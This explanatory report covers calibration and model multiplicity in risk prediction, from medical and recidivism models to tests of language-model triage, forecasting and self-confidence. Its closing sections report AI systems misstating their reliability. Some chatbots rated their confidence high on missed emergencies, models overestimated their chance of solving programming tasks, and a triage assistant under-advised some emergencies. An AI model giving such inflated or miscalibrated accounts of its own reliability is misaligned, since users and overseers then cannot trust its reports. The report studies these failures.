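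Tests on 11 public data sets with up to 3.2 million records measured the multicalibration error of logistic regression forecasts over a large collection of automatically generated groups. MCGrad reduced this error by 56% on average, compared with 10% for isotonic regression and 1% for the original algorithm. On a short list of groups chosen in advance, MCGrad reduced the error by 54%, only slightly more than the 51% achieved by a rival method that had been given the list.

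The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Tax and colleagues measure errors relative to chance variation. With millions of records, a tiny error can therefore produce a high score, and correcting it can produce a large percentage improvement. They also started from a simple model and added a flexible one, so some of the gain may have come from better prediction in general. Hansen and colleagues had found that more flexible models, with ordinary training, often had little left to correct.

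Results from Meta's live systems suggest that MCGrad is useful, but they don't directly show that it makes forecasts right within groups, because they measure each model's performance across all cases rather than in its worst group. In live trials on 27 models, MCGrad significantly outperformed Platt scaling, a simple recalibration method, on 24. In a separate comparison on 120 models, it improved overall calibration for 86%. Calibration became worse for some models. Tax and colleagues checked a sample of these failures and traced most of them to mistakes such as training and testing on different populations.

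Globus-Harris and Livni Navon have since shown that if the trees are flexible enough to shift any listed group within any range of forecasts, the final forecasts are multicalibrated after one round of grouping similar values together. More flexible trees give stronger guarantees but need more data, so the method doesn't necessarily need less data than the older algorithms. The researchers leave open whether explicit multicalibration is worth the training data it uses.

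### Groups and features that nobody listed

Automatic searches like MCGrad's make testers less likely to overlook a group, but they can find only groups that are large enough and can be defined by the recorded characteristics. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledge the extreme case, in which the lender knows only whether an applicant belongs to the poor community. Nobody can then identify the members who would repay, and a model that gives the whole community the same low chance of repaying is perfectly multicalibrated.

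Roth and colleagues answer this kind of objection by saying that anything important a model is missing about a person can be added to her record. Their guarantee would hold even if the record listed the position of every molecule in her body. But somebody has to know what is missing and be able to collect it. If Medicare's billing codes don't record which patients at small hospitals were too frail to transfer, dividing the billing data into a million groups will not reveal it.

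## Comparing models that pass the same test

Researchers can find errors inside a group without first finding the right subgroup to test. One way is to build many models that do about equally well on group tests and compare their estimates for the same person. Another is to simulate the data, so they know the truth about every case and can count a method's mistakes.

When models use the same information about a patient but give her different risks, they can't all be right, by the same logic that Roth and colleagues applied to groups. If K models give her the estimates p₁ to p_K, with average p̄, and the true risk for people with her record is q, then

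(1/K) Σ (p_k − q)² = (p̄ − q)² + (1/K) Σ (p_k − p̄)²

The left side is the models' average squared error for this patient. The last term is the spread of the estimates around their average, which anyone can calculate without knowing q or waiting for an outcome. The average squared error can't be smaller than this spread, but it can be much larger because it also includes the error that the models share, which is unknown.

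### 59,400 models for the same 100 patients

Barreñada and colleagues used this design to study ovarian tumours. Doctors commonly use a 10% risk that a tumour is cancerous as the threshold for specialized surgery. The researchers set aside 100 patients from the university hospital in Leuven, Belgium, and used every model to estimate each patient's risk.

The researchers started with a logistic regression that used six predictors, including the patient's age, the tumour's size and a blood marker called CA125. They then varied the approach in ways that another competent team might have chosen. They combined 33 modelling methods (27 versions of logistic regression and six methods based on decision trees) with six ways of measuring tumours and filling in missing blood tests, and with training data from three hospitals, in Leuven, Malmö and Rome. They trained each of the 594 combinations on 100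 random samples of patients, which produced 59,400 models, and then repeated this with larger samples. Because each hospital had only about 1,000 real patients to train on, they generated 100,000 synthetic patients per hospital to resemble the real ones.

For each patient, the 95% range is the gap between the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the models' estimates. The last column gives the average share of models whose estimates fell on the opposite side of the 10% threshold from the majority. This share can't exceed 50%.

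| What varied | Training cases | Average AUC | Average 95% range per patient (points) | Models against the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample only | 400 | 0.92 | 22 | 6% |
| Random sample only | 2,000 | 0.92 | 10 | 2% |
| Random sample only | 10,000 | 0.93 | 4 | 1% |
| Everything | 400 | 0.92 | 46 | 12% |
| Everything | 2,000 | 0.93 | 41 | 11% |
| Everything | 10,000 | 0.93 | 39 | 11% |

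More training data nearly eliminated the variation due to random sampling, which is the only kind an ordinary confidence interval measures, but it barely reduced the rest. With 10,000 training cases, the 95% range of one patient's estimates was still 98 or 99 points (the paper gives both figures), almost the whole scale.

The models differed more than their average AUC suggests. With 10,000 training cases, individual models had AUCs from 0.83 to 0.98. Some were badly calibrated, and some would have led to worse decisions than sending every patient for surgery. Part of the 39-point range therefore comes from models that a careful tester would have rejected. The training hospitals also differed, with about 50% of tumours malignant in the Rome data and 23% in the Malmö data. A test on enough Leuven patients could reveal that a model trained at another hospital gave risk estimates that were too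 high or too low for them.

A narrower comparison better shows how far models that pass the same test can disagree. When the 27 logistic regressions differed only in modelling choices and had 10,000 training cases, their AUCs were between 0.89 and 0.93. With only 100 test patients, the standard error of each AUC is about 0.03, so the test could hardly have ruled out any of them. Their estimates for each patient had an average range of 11 points, and the largest range for any patient was 44 points. The average is far below the 39 points in the wider comparison, but still nearly three times the range from sampling alone.

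Barreñada and colleagues acknowledge that they had not fixed a protocol in advance and that they used synthetic patients for the larger samples. When they trained models on samples of 400 real patients, the average range was again 46 points. They also note that ovarian cancer was common in their data, which produces wider ranges than a rare outcome would. But every model used the same six predictors, and letting teams choose their own would have added another source of disagreement. On balance, they think they probably underestimated the uncertainty.

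### Earlier studies of heart disease and stroke

Two earlier studies found similar disagreement using records from English general practices. Doctors there use the QRISK models to help decide who should take statins, which lower cholesterol.

Pate, Emsley and colleagues (2019), in *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making*, used data on nearly 3.9 million patients. They started with a model using QRISK2's variables and added others in stages, including anxiety, region and calendar year. Among women whose ten-year risk was 9% to 10% in the first model, 95% had a risk between 4.4% and 16.3% in the final one. For men the range was 4.6% to 15.8%. Yet the C statistic, a version of the AUC for events that happen over time, rose only from 0.86 to 0.87 for women. The first model's 95% confidence interval for these women ran, on average, from 9.1% to 9.9%, so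 a doctor could not detect the variation between models from it.

Some of this variation is compatible with both models being right, because the final model uses more information about each woman. But the largest single cause was that the first model didn't account for cardiovascular disease becoming about 4% rarer each year. Pate and colleagues calculated that 3.8 million of the 6.7 million people in England whom the first model put above the 10% threshold for statins would fall below it under the final model.

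An ordinary group test on recent patients could have caught this fault, because the first model would have predicted too many cases among them. Pate and colleagues drew their test patients at random from the same years as their training patients, so the overall match looked good. But even without the calendar variable, the other additions spread the women's estimates from 7.7% to 16.1%.

*Consistency of variety of machine learning and statistical models* (Li, Sperrin and colleagues, 2020) compared 19 prediction methods on 3.66 million patients. All had C statistics of about 0.87. For patients with a risk of about 10% under the QRISK3 model, one random forest predicted risks of 2.9% to 9.2%, and one neural network predicted 2.4% to 7.2%. Of the 223,815 patients with a QRISK3 risk above 7.5%, 57.8% would fall below that level under another model.

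Here too, part of the disagreement came from a mistake that a group test can detect. Many of the machine-learning models treated patients who left their practice before the ten years were up as if they had stayed healthy, so they underestimated risk. All the models had similar Brier scores, but a calibration plot showed the underestimation. For patients with a QRISK3 estimate of about 10%, the neural network's estimates were all lower, so counting the events among those patients would show which model was further off, as in the reconciliation procedure of Roth and colleagues. Disagreement is harder to resolve when one model's estimates are higher for some patients and lower for others, and each group is too small to test.

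### Models that differ only by chance

Models can disagree even when their designers make the same choices. For *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues trained neural networks to diagnose disease from medical images. They trained 50 models for each combination of image type and network design, varying only the random starting weights of the last layer. Only two of the 1,000 models in the main experiments were statistically distinguishable from the most accurate model of the same design.

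The share of images on which the 50 models did not all agree ranged from 1.2% for one design on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasounds. An image is included in these figures even if only one model disagreed with the other 49. The test sets also limited what the researchers could detect. Accuracy among breast ultrasound models of one design varied by as much as 16 percentage points, but the test couldn't distinguish them.

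Singh and Castillo (*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, 2026) found less disagreement in Catalonia, where prisons use a statistical tool to assess the risk that someone will return to prison after release. They built 78 alternative scoring systems with similar accuracy. Two systems chosen at random made the same yes-or-no prediction for 91% of people, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70%. Most of the disagreement concerned people whose scores were close to the cutoff.

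The scoring systems had to meet extra conditions, such as never lowering a person's score for an adverse factor. Singh and Castillo suggest that these conditions may have kept the systems closer together. Comparing yes-or-no predictions also hides some disagreement. With a 50% cutoff, models that estimate a person's risk at 12% and 45% count as agreeing because both predict "no".

### Agreement does not prove accuracy

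The Catalan systems agreed much more often than they were right. The models from which the researchers began their search correctly classified about 65% of the 1,881 people released in 2019. Suppose the 78 systems were about as accurate. When two yes-or-no predictions differ, exactly one is wrong, so the share of people for whom both are wrong is

error rate − (disagreement rate / 2) = 35% − 4.5% = 30.5%

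On this estimate, two systems would make the same wrong prediction for about three people in ten, which is a third of the cases where they agree. Some of these errors are unavoidable, because no one can be certain who will return to prison, even with a perfect risk estimate. But if assessors tried a second system and got the same answer, the prisoner would learn little about whether it was correct.

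Lockfisch and colleagues likewise found images that their models consistently misdiagnosed. Models trained on the same records tend to share errors because they lack the same variables and learn from the same mislabelled cases. If a tumour is dangerous for a reason that none of Barreñada's six predictors captures, all 59,400 models could underestimate its risk. Agreement also depends on which models researchers compare. The 100 logistic regressions trained on different samples of 10,000 cases had an average range of 4 points, and someone who had seen only those models might have concluded that the estimates were precise.

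### Simulated hospitals of known quality

A simulation can also reveal shared errors. Unlike the Medicare tests, it can show how many individual hospitals a rating method gets wrong.

In *Quality of Quality Measurement*, Glance, Li and Dick (2016) simulated hospitals that perform heart bypass surgery, including some with twice the average hospital's rate of death or major complications. They rated the hospitals with two kinds of model, one that shrinks each hospital's estimate toward the average and one that doesn't. The table shows the results for hospitals with 200 cases, a volume the researchers describe as typical for many procedures.

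| | With shrinkage | Without shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| Poor hospitals missed | 90.6% | 65.3% |
| Hospitals rated poor that were actually average | 5.3% | 38.9% |

The second row is a share of the hospitals that the model rated poor, so it doesn't mean that 38.9% of average hospitals were rated poor. For every 100 truly poor hospitals, the model with shrinkage would identify about 9 and wrongly rate at most one average hospital as poor. The model without shrinkage would identify about 35 and wrongly rate about 22 average hospitals as poor.

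Glance, Li and Dick prefer shrinkage because they assume that wrongly rating an average hospital as poor is worse than missing a poor one. That assumption may suit an insurer that ties payments to ratings. A patient choosing where to have surgery might reasonably consider missing a poor hospital worse, since avoiding an average one by mistake does her little harm if there is another nearby. Neither method finds most of the poor hospitals at this volume, although both become highly accurate when hospitals have very many cases and the poor ones are very bad.

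Hansen, Pourghaderi and colleagues (2025) later used a simulation to estimate how many cases are enough, in *Accuracy of site benchmarking in clinical quality registries of varying size*. They doubled the rate of bad outcomes at about 5% of hospitals, then tried to identify those hospitals without shrinkage. Accuracy levelled off only once hospitals averaged 100 to 150 bad outcomes each. For an outcome that affects 5% of patients, that means at least 2,000 patients per hospital. With 20 patients per hospital, the best methods did little better than guessing.

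Adding more hospitals barely changed the accuracy of individual ratings, although it would make a group test more powerful. If the threshold of 100 bad outcomes also holds for heart attacks, a hospital would need about 670 heart attack patients to reach it, given a 15% death rate. Some hospitals in the busiest fifth of the Medicare test had fewer than 500 over three years.

These results depend on what the researchers chose to simulate. In both studies, poorly performing hospitals had twice the normal rate of bad outcomes, and hospitals that are only slightly worse than average would be harder to find. Hansen and colleagues also gave their models a fairly good measure of how ill each patient was, which billing records may not provide.

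### Is it fair to use one model when another would decide differently?

Barreñada and colleagues do not think their results count against using prediction models. They argue that improving outcomes for patients as a whole is sufficient reason to use a model, even if an equally useful one would recommend a different treatment for some of the same people. Before anyone knows which patients the models will disagree about, each patient can expect to do better with either model than with neither. They add that doctors should tell patients how uncertain the estimates are, and should consider the estimates without being bound by them.

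Critics are more concerned with how an institution can justify its decision to the person who loses out. *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of a bank that refuses someone a loan. The bank will find it harder to explain why it had to use its model if an equally accurate one would have approved the loan. Ganesh, Daldaban and colleagues (2024), in *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals*, similarly argue that a choice between models may seem unimportant on average but severely affect individuals.

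The two positions are compatible because they concern different questions. A hospital can be right to adopt a model because it helps patients on average, and still owe a particular patient a better reason for refusing treatment than the model's output. How much this matters depends partly on whether the person has other options. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) treats arbitrariness as a significant concern where people lack equivalent opportunities elsewhere. A prisoner denied parole has no other parole system to apply to, while a rejected borrower may be able to try a bank that uses a different model.

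Institutions can also use the disagreement between models. Lockfisch and colleagues propose running several models and sending a case to a human expert when too few of them agree. Singh and Castillo would give each prisoner the lowest score that any of the 78 systems produces, on the principle that doubt should favour the defendant. Compared with the models they started from, this cut the share of non-returning prisoners wrongly predicted to return from 43% to 28%, but raised the share of returning prisoners whom the prediction missed from 17% to 31%. The same rule would be unsuitable for estimating probabilities, because taking the lowest estimate from a set of calibrated models for each person would make the group total too low.

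An arbitrary difference between models matters less if the people making decisions don't follow the score closely. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, using 19,545 applications to a selective American university. They built two similarly accurate models to predict admission and randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers would see. The two models' scores, on a scale from 1 to 10, differed for more than 70% of applicants. Seeing the more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission, even when the two scores were far apart. But the officers also had essays and recommendation letters, and the university never accepted or rejected anyone on the score alone. If a rule offered treatment to everyone above a 10% risk and nobody below it, the choice of model would determine whether a patient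 was offered treatment whenever the two models' estimates fell on opposite sides of 10%.

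## Tests of AI systems' risk estimates for people and events

The models in these comparisons had all learned from records that included the outcome being predicted. A language model can estimate a person's risk without that kind of training if a user describes the person and asks for a probability. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) tested whether such probabilities are calibrated.

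Researchers gave 17 language models ten facts about each of 160,000 people in a 2018 US census survey and asked whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. Ten facts don't determine someone's income, so even an ideal model would often have to give a middling probability. In one version of the test, the researchers asked a multiple-choice question and scored it using the probabilities the model assigned to the two answer letters. In the other, they asked the model to state a probability as a number.

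The main measure was the expected calibration error. It divides the scores into ten ranges, takes the gap between the average score and the actual share of high earners in each, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to ranges with more people. The table shows results for four models tuned to follow instructions.

| Model | Calibration error, multiple choice (points) | Calibration error, stated number (points) | AUC, multiple choice | AUC, stated number |
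|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 24 | 5 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 21 | 11 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3 70B | 27 | 25 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Yi 34B | 19 | 22 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

Changing the question cut GPT-4o mini's calibration error from 24 points to 5 for the same people and facts. All four models ranked people better than a logistic regression trained on 1.5 million census records, which had an AUC of 0.79, but the regression's calibration error was only 3 points. Newer models may do better than these 2024 ones, but a tester would still have to validate a model together with the question that people will ask it.

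Cruz and colleagues also checked calibration within the three largest racial groups. The worst case was Mixtral 8x22B, which gave Black people scores 17 points lower on average than Asian people with the same actual chance of a high income. Most of the models did not show such a large gap. They compared people by race alone, so the test could miss errors that affect narrower groups, such as older Black women.

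### A health model at home and abroad

A specialized model avoids the wording problem because its input has a fixed form. Delphi-2M, which Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, describe, uses the same basic design as a language model but reads a person's past diagnoses instead of text. It estimates a daily rate, λ, for each of 1,256 diagnoses and for death. If the rate stays constant, the chance of the event within a year is

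1 − exp(−365.25 × λ)

so a rate of 0.0001 per day means a 3.6% chance.

The researchers trained the model on data from 402,799 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study, and kept 100,639 others for validation. They checked calibration separately for men and women, in five-year age bands and at different levels of predicted risk. The predicted rates closely matched the observed ones. Checking these groups is a much stricter test than comparing totals for the whole population, though people of the same age, sex and predicted risk can still have very different medical histories.

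They then applied the model, unchanged, to 1.93 million Danes. The average AUC was 0.67, compared with 0.69 in a similar test on British data. The model ranked Danes almost as well as Britons, but AUC doesn't measure whether its predicted rates were right for Denmark. That is worth checking, because *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) found that, across six groups of surgical patients, calibration got worse as the test patients differed more from those used to build the model.

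Humpherys and Jones use invented figures for a breast-imaging model to show how large the effect can be. At the clinic where its developers built the model, 90% of scans are "probably benign" and 10% are "low suspicion". For one scan, the model assigns these categories probabilities of 70% and 30%, which imply a 2.5% risk of cancer. At a clinic where 60% of scans are "probably benign" and 40% are "low suspicion", the correct probabilities for an identical image are 28% and 72%, and the risk is 4.6%.

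A test on data from the same source as the training data can also miss faults that both sets of records share. About 93% of septicaemia diagnoses in UK Biobank came from hospitals, and Delphi-2M predicts septicaemia at eight times the rate for people with any other hospital record as for people without one. Some of that difference is real, since people who go to hospital are sicker. But UK Biobank also lacked hospital records for some participants, and Shmatko and colleagues think the model learned which records were missing. Its estimates could be calibrated on data with the same gaps but wrong for a patient with complete records.

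In another experiment, Delphi-2M used records up to age 60 to simulate one possible medical future for each of more than 63,000 participants. The simulated disease rates at ages 70 to 75 matched the real ones well. But 17% of the simulated diagnoses were correct in the first year, and fewer than 14% after 20 years, compared with 12% to 13% for guesses based on age and sex alone. These low figures don't prove that the underlying probabilities were wrong, because each simulation is a random draw. However, the experiment shows that a model can reproduce a population's future disease rates while being only slightly better than age and sex at predicting a particular person's diagnoses.

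### From a diagnosis to a risk

To show how much risk a single reported diagnosis can hide, Humpherys and Jones use a hypothetical patient who has chest discomfort.

| Possible cause | Probability | Risk of death or cardiac arrest within 30 days | Contribution to overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflux | 52% | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| Muscle or bone pain | 18% | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| Acute coronary syndrome | 18% | 15% | 2.70% |
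| Blood clot in the lung | 8% | 10% | 0.80% |
| Torn aorta | 4% | 50% | 2.00% |
| All causes | 100% | | 5.57% |

Reflux is the most likely diagnosis, and patients with reflux have a 0.1% risk. This patient's risk is more than fifty times higher because she may not have reflux. A tool that reported only "reflux" could be right more often than one that reported any other diagnosis, and still lead a doctor to send her home.

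Multiplying and adding in this way gives the right risk only if the probabilities of the causes are right for this patient and her other details don't affect her risk once the cause is known. A group test of the diagnoses checks only the first condition, and only on average. If a torn aorta is deadlier for an 80-year-old than for a 50-year-old, a model with perfect diagnostic probabilities will still give one of them the wrong risk. Testers therefore also need to check the final risk against deaths.

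### The same case, asked twice

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, an assistant for the public's medical questions, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested the assistant on 60 patient descriptions written by doctors, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and sex, and whether family or friends had played down the symptoms.

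In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%), the assistant advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. All 64 responses came from four descriptions of two conditions, an asthma attack and a diabetic emergency, and 28 of the 33 errors involved asthma. The assistant never made this mistake in another 128 responses about textbook emergencies such as stroke. The error rate across both sets is 17%, so the 52% figure depends heavily on which emergencies the testers chose.

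Details that should not have mattered sometimes changed the response. When a patient reported thoughts of taking a lot of pills, a crisis-line message appeared in all 16 versions without laboratory results and in none of the 16 with normal results.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, questioned how much of the error rate came from the test itself. They gave the same 60 descriptions to six other models in several formats. On the four emergency descriptions, the models recommended too little urgency 17% of the time in the original exam-like format, which required one of four letters as the answer. They did so 50% of the time when the researchers rewrote the descriptions as ordinary patient messages and let the models answer freely, and 21% of the time when the models received the rewritten messages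 but had to answer with a letter.

An earlier experiment by the same team had the opposite result. On a different asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 runs when it had to choose a letter and in all 25 when it could answer freely. Part of the inconsistency comes from grading. Every free-text error on the four emergencies was advice to be seen the same day, but the graders' scale had no option between "within 24–48 hours" and "emergency department now".

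A chatbot can give different advice when asked the same question in the same words. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots 150 questions about breathing problems twice, about ten days apart. The two answers were clinically consistent for 94% of questions with ChatGPT-5.5, 89% with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 85% with Grok 4.1. The researchers used the public websites, so they couldn't tell whether a change came from chance or from an update to the model.

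When a tool states probabilities, this kind of variation can cancel out in a total. If patients have a 20% risk and the tool randomly assigns each of them 10% or 30%, comparing outcomes by stated risk would expose the problem, because both groups would have the outcome equally often. Asking the tool to rate its confidence may not help. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots rated their confidence as high in 95.6% of responses, including all 23 in which they missed an emergency.

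### Forecasts of future events

Forecasting tournaments avoid one weakness of these tests, since nobody knows the answers when the models respond. ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a similar result from the forecasting site Metaculus. A team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals' lead was about 20 points.

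Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, disputes the ForecastBench comparison in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*. The company points out that the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems have answered different ones, so the result depends on a statistical adjustment for differences in question difficulty. The Metaculus result doesn't have this problem, because the professionals and bots competed in the same season.

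Both contests rank forecasters by their average score over all questions, which doesn't show whether a system is calibrated overall or on particular subjects, such as wars or share prices. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested calibration directly, using 300 questions from a prediction market, and concluded that it was a particular weakness of language models. But some subjects had only one to four questions, far too few to test. Even if all 300 questions were sorted into ten equal groups, each would have only 30, and the observed frequency of events given a 50% chance would have a standard error of about 9 percentage points.

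Some forecasts can never be checked against an outcome. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges for AI. One example is a forecast of how a Democratic victory in the next election would affect the chance of a stock market crash. If the Democrats lose, no one will find out whether the forecast was right.

### Checking forecasts before the outcome

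Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, test such forecasts against each other. They ask a model several related questions separately and check whether its answers obey the rules of probability. Four of their ten rules are:

| Questions | Rule |
|---|---|
| An event and its opposite | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 |
| The same event in different words | The two probabilities must be equal |
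| An event A that implies another, B | P(A) ≤ P(B) |
| A conditional forecast | P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) |

A failed consistency check shows that at least one of the forecasts being compared is wrong, even before the outcome is known, which a group test generally can't do. If a model gives an event a 50% chance and its opposite 60%, the two forecasts are off by at least 10 points in total, so at least one is off by 5 or more.

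To compare violations of different rules, Paleka and colleagues calculate how much a gambler could be sure of winning by betting against the model. Suppose the model's probabilities are the prices of tickets that pay $1 if the forecast comes true. A gambler could sell one ticket on the event for 50 cents and one on its opposite for 60 cents, then pay out exactly $1 whatever happens. In the researchers' version, prices move as the gambler trades, so the guaranteed profit is smaller. For an event given probability p and its opposite given q, it is

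−2 log[√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)]

For 50% and 60%, this is about 0.01. For 89% and 1%, whose sum is also 10 points away from 100%, it is 0.057, because the measure gives more weight to errors near 0% or 100%.

The researchers counted a profit of 0.01 or more as a failure. On questions from forecasting sites, OpenAI's o1-mini, a 2024 model, failed 58% of the checks on opposites and 56% of those on rewordings. Across the models tested, failures on conditional forecasts correlated strongly with poor accuracy (0.92 and 0.71 on two sets of questions). For opposites, the correlation was 0.60 on one set and −0.36 on the other. Paleka and colleagues caution that they tested few forecasters, and that better models may simply be both more consistent and more accurate.

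Passing these consistency checks proves much less than failing them, because they only test whether a forecaster's probabilities fit together. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes the checks on opposites and rewordings, but would fail a check on a three-candidate race because the probabilities would add up to 150%. If one forecaster gives the three candidates 70%, 20% and 10%, and another gives them 10%, 20% and 70%, both can obey every rule, yet at least one is badly wrong.

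In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) measured how much consistency helps a more recent system, GPT-5.1 with news search. They used 1,587 ForecastBench questions and generated related questions for each. The table compares several ways of adjusting the forecasts, and negative figures are improvements.

| Adjustment | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of the rules on sums |
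|---|---|---|
| Move to the nearest consistent numbers | −2.8% | −100% |
| Have a language model reconcile the forecasts, without special training | +4.0% | −100% |
| Average ten runs of the forecaster | −6.6% | −42% |
| Train a model to reconcile the forecasts using the forecaster's reasoning | −9.3% | −86% |

The two methods that removed every violation either improved accuracy the least or reduced it. The trained model improved accuracy the most, but its improvement fell from 9.3% to 2.7% without the forecaster's reasoning. Most of the benefit therefore came from reconsidering the evidence behind the forecasts, not from making the probabilities consistent.

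### The Medicare test for an AI triage tool

Consistency checks don't require outcome data, but they can't show whether a tool's estimates match what happens to patients. The matched test of Medicare's hospital death rates examined this by checking whether a model could predict the result of a separate study. Researchers could do the same for a hypothetical AI tool that reads messages to a health service and estimates each patient's probability of needing emergency treatment within seven days. The test would have four steps, illustrated here with invented numbers.

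1. **Freeze the estimates.** The testers save the exact model, instructions and settings, and record an estimate for every patient before the outcome. If answers vary between runs, they decide in advance whether to use the first answer or an average, depending on which one patients will receive.
2. **Choose general advice known without the tool.** Suppose doctors already advise people who left hospital within the past month to seek help sooner than others with the same symptoms.
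3. **Run an independent matched study.** Researchers who haven't seen the estimates find 1,500 recently discharged patients and match each to five others with similar symptoms, age and medical history. They find that 12% of the first group and 7% of the second need emergency treatment.
4. **Predict the study's result.** The testers average the saved estimates for the same patients and compare them with these rates.

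| | Recently discharged | Matched patients | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 12% | 7% | 5 points |
| Tool A | 8% | 7% | 1 point |
| Tool B | 15% | 10% | 5 points |

Tool A underestimates the risk for recently discharged patients by 4 points. Chance can't explain that gap, because the standard error of their observed rate is about 0.8 points. Tool B also fails, because it overestimates both groups' rates by 3 points even though it predicts the difference between them perfectly. George and colleagues' full model did the same to a lesser degree.

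Much of the procedure transfers well. It uses only the tool's estimates and the patients' outcomes, so it works even if nobody understands how the tool reaches its answers. It also doesn't rely on doctors' opinions about the right level of urgency, and those opinions can differ a good deal. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues asked a doctor to review 15 disputed chatbot answers, the doctor's choice fell within the benchmark's accepted range for only six. However, the tool would have to run silently during the test, because patients who act on its estimates may change their outcomes.

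The first difficulty is that the tool may change. Medicare's model stayed much the same for a decade, but a company can replace the model behind a chatbot overnight, and a pass for the old version doesn't establish that the new one would pass. Humpherys and Jones recommend repeating validation whenever the model, the patients or the interface changes. If a tool changes every few months, a year-long study would always be out of date. Testers could shorten the delay by keeping the patients' original messages and running each new version on them, provided the new version had not been trained on those patients' outcomes.

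A language model's training data probably also included the general advice, but that doesn't invalidate the test. George and colleagues included hospital volume in their revised models because earlier research had linked it to death rates, and the models still had to predict the size of the effect in new patients. A tool that does well on advice found in medical textbooks may still do badly on patterns that few people have written about. If the matched study itself was in the training data, the tool could just repeat its result. Testers should therefore use patients who fell ill after the model's training ended, and include some advice that is not widely known.

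It is also harder to know where to look for a language model's errors. Critics of Medicare's formula knew which hospitals to check because it pulled small hospitals toward the national average. A language model has no such formula to inspect, so its worst errors may affect a group that no existing advice mentions. Testers can look for possible errors by finding patients to whom a second tool gives very different risks, as in the reconciliation method of Roth and colleagues, but this can't reveal errors that both tools share.

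## Tests of AI systems' estimates of their own success

An AI system can also estimate the chance that its own answer is right or that it will finish a task. Testers can check these estimates more directly than estimates of a patient's risk because they can repeat the task. For example, a tester can ask an AI agent (a system that works through many steps on its own, using tools) to fix the same software bug 100 times and count the successes. If the agent's true success rate on that bug is 70%, the standard error of the measured rate is about 19 percentage points with six runs and less than 5 with 100.

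People who rely on an AI system's estimates can rarely check them by having the system repeat the task. Someone with a new bug, for example, has no answer key to show which attempts fixed it. She has to decide whether to trust the estimate for her task based on tests on other tasks.

### Where the estimates come from

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence in an answer is to ask it for a percentage. Another is to read off the probability the model assigns to the words of its answer, such as the letter "B" in a multiple-choice test. This works less well for longer answers, because the probability may be split among different phrasings of the same fact. Asking the question several times and grouping the answers by meaning avoids that problem. If seven out of ten answers mean the same thing, the confidence is 70%. But this method can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time.

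*How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Araki and colleagues, 2020) found that the answer probabilities of three early language models were poorly calibrated. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) found that the larger models it tested were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions when these were suitably formatted. When the models answered open questions and then estimated the probability that each answer was true, the estimates were also fairly good. The researchers then trained models to predict, before proposing an answer, whether they would know it. These predictions generalized only partly to new kinds of task, where they were less well calibrated.

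Models can also learn to state accurate confidence. Reasoning models usually learn from a reward for correct answers, which doesn't depend on how confident they say they are. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a reward that does. If c is the stated confidence and z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

z − (c − z)²

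If a model has a chance p of being right and reports a confidence of c, its expected reward is p² − (c − p)². For a given p, this is highest when c equals p. It also rises with p, so the model is rewarded both for being right and for reporting its chances accurately. A model that is right 60% of the time receives an average reward of 0.36 if it reports 60% confidence, and 0.27 if it reports 90%.

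*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* tested another form of confidence training on several model families and sizes. The method improved calibration in each without reducing accuracy. But *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) found that even after such training, models tend to state the same few confidence values for both right and wrong answers. It proposes taking the confidence from the model's output probabilities instead of having the model write a number.

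### Confidence before, during and after a task

For a long task, a model's estimate of its chance of success is most useful before the work starts, when a user can still give the job to someone else. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from three families to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks, and separately had them attempt the tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate. Most could rank the tasks by their chance of success better than chance alone would, but newer and larger models were generally no better at this, except in the Claude family.

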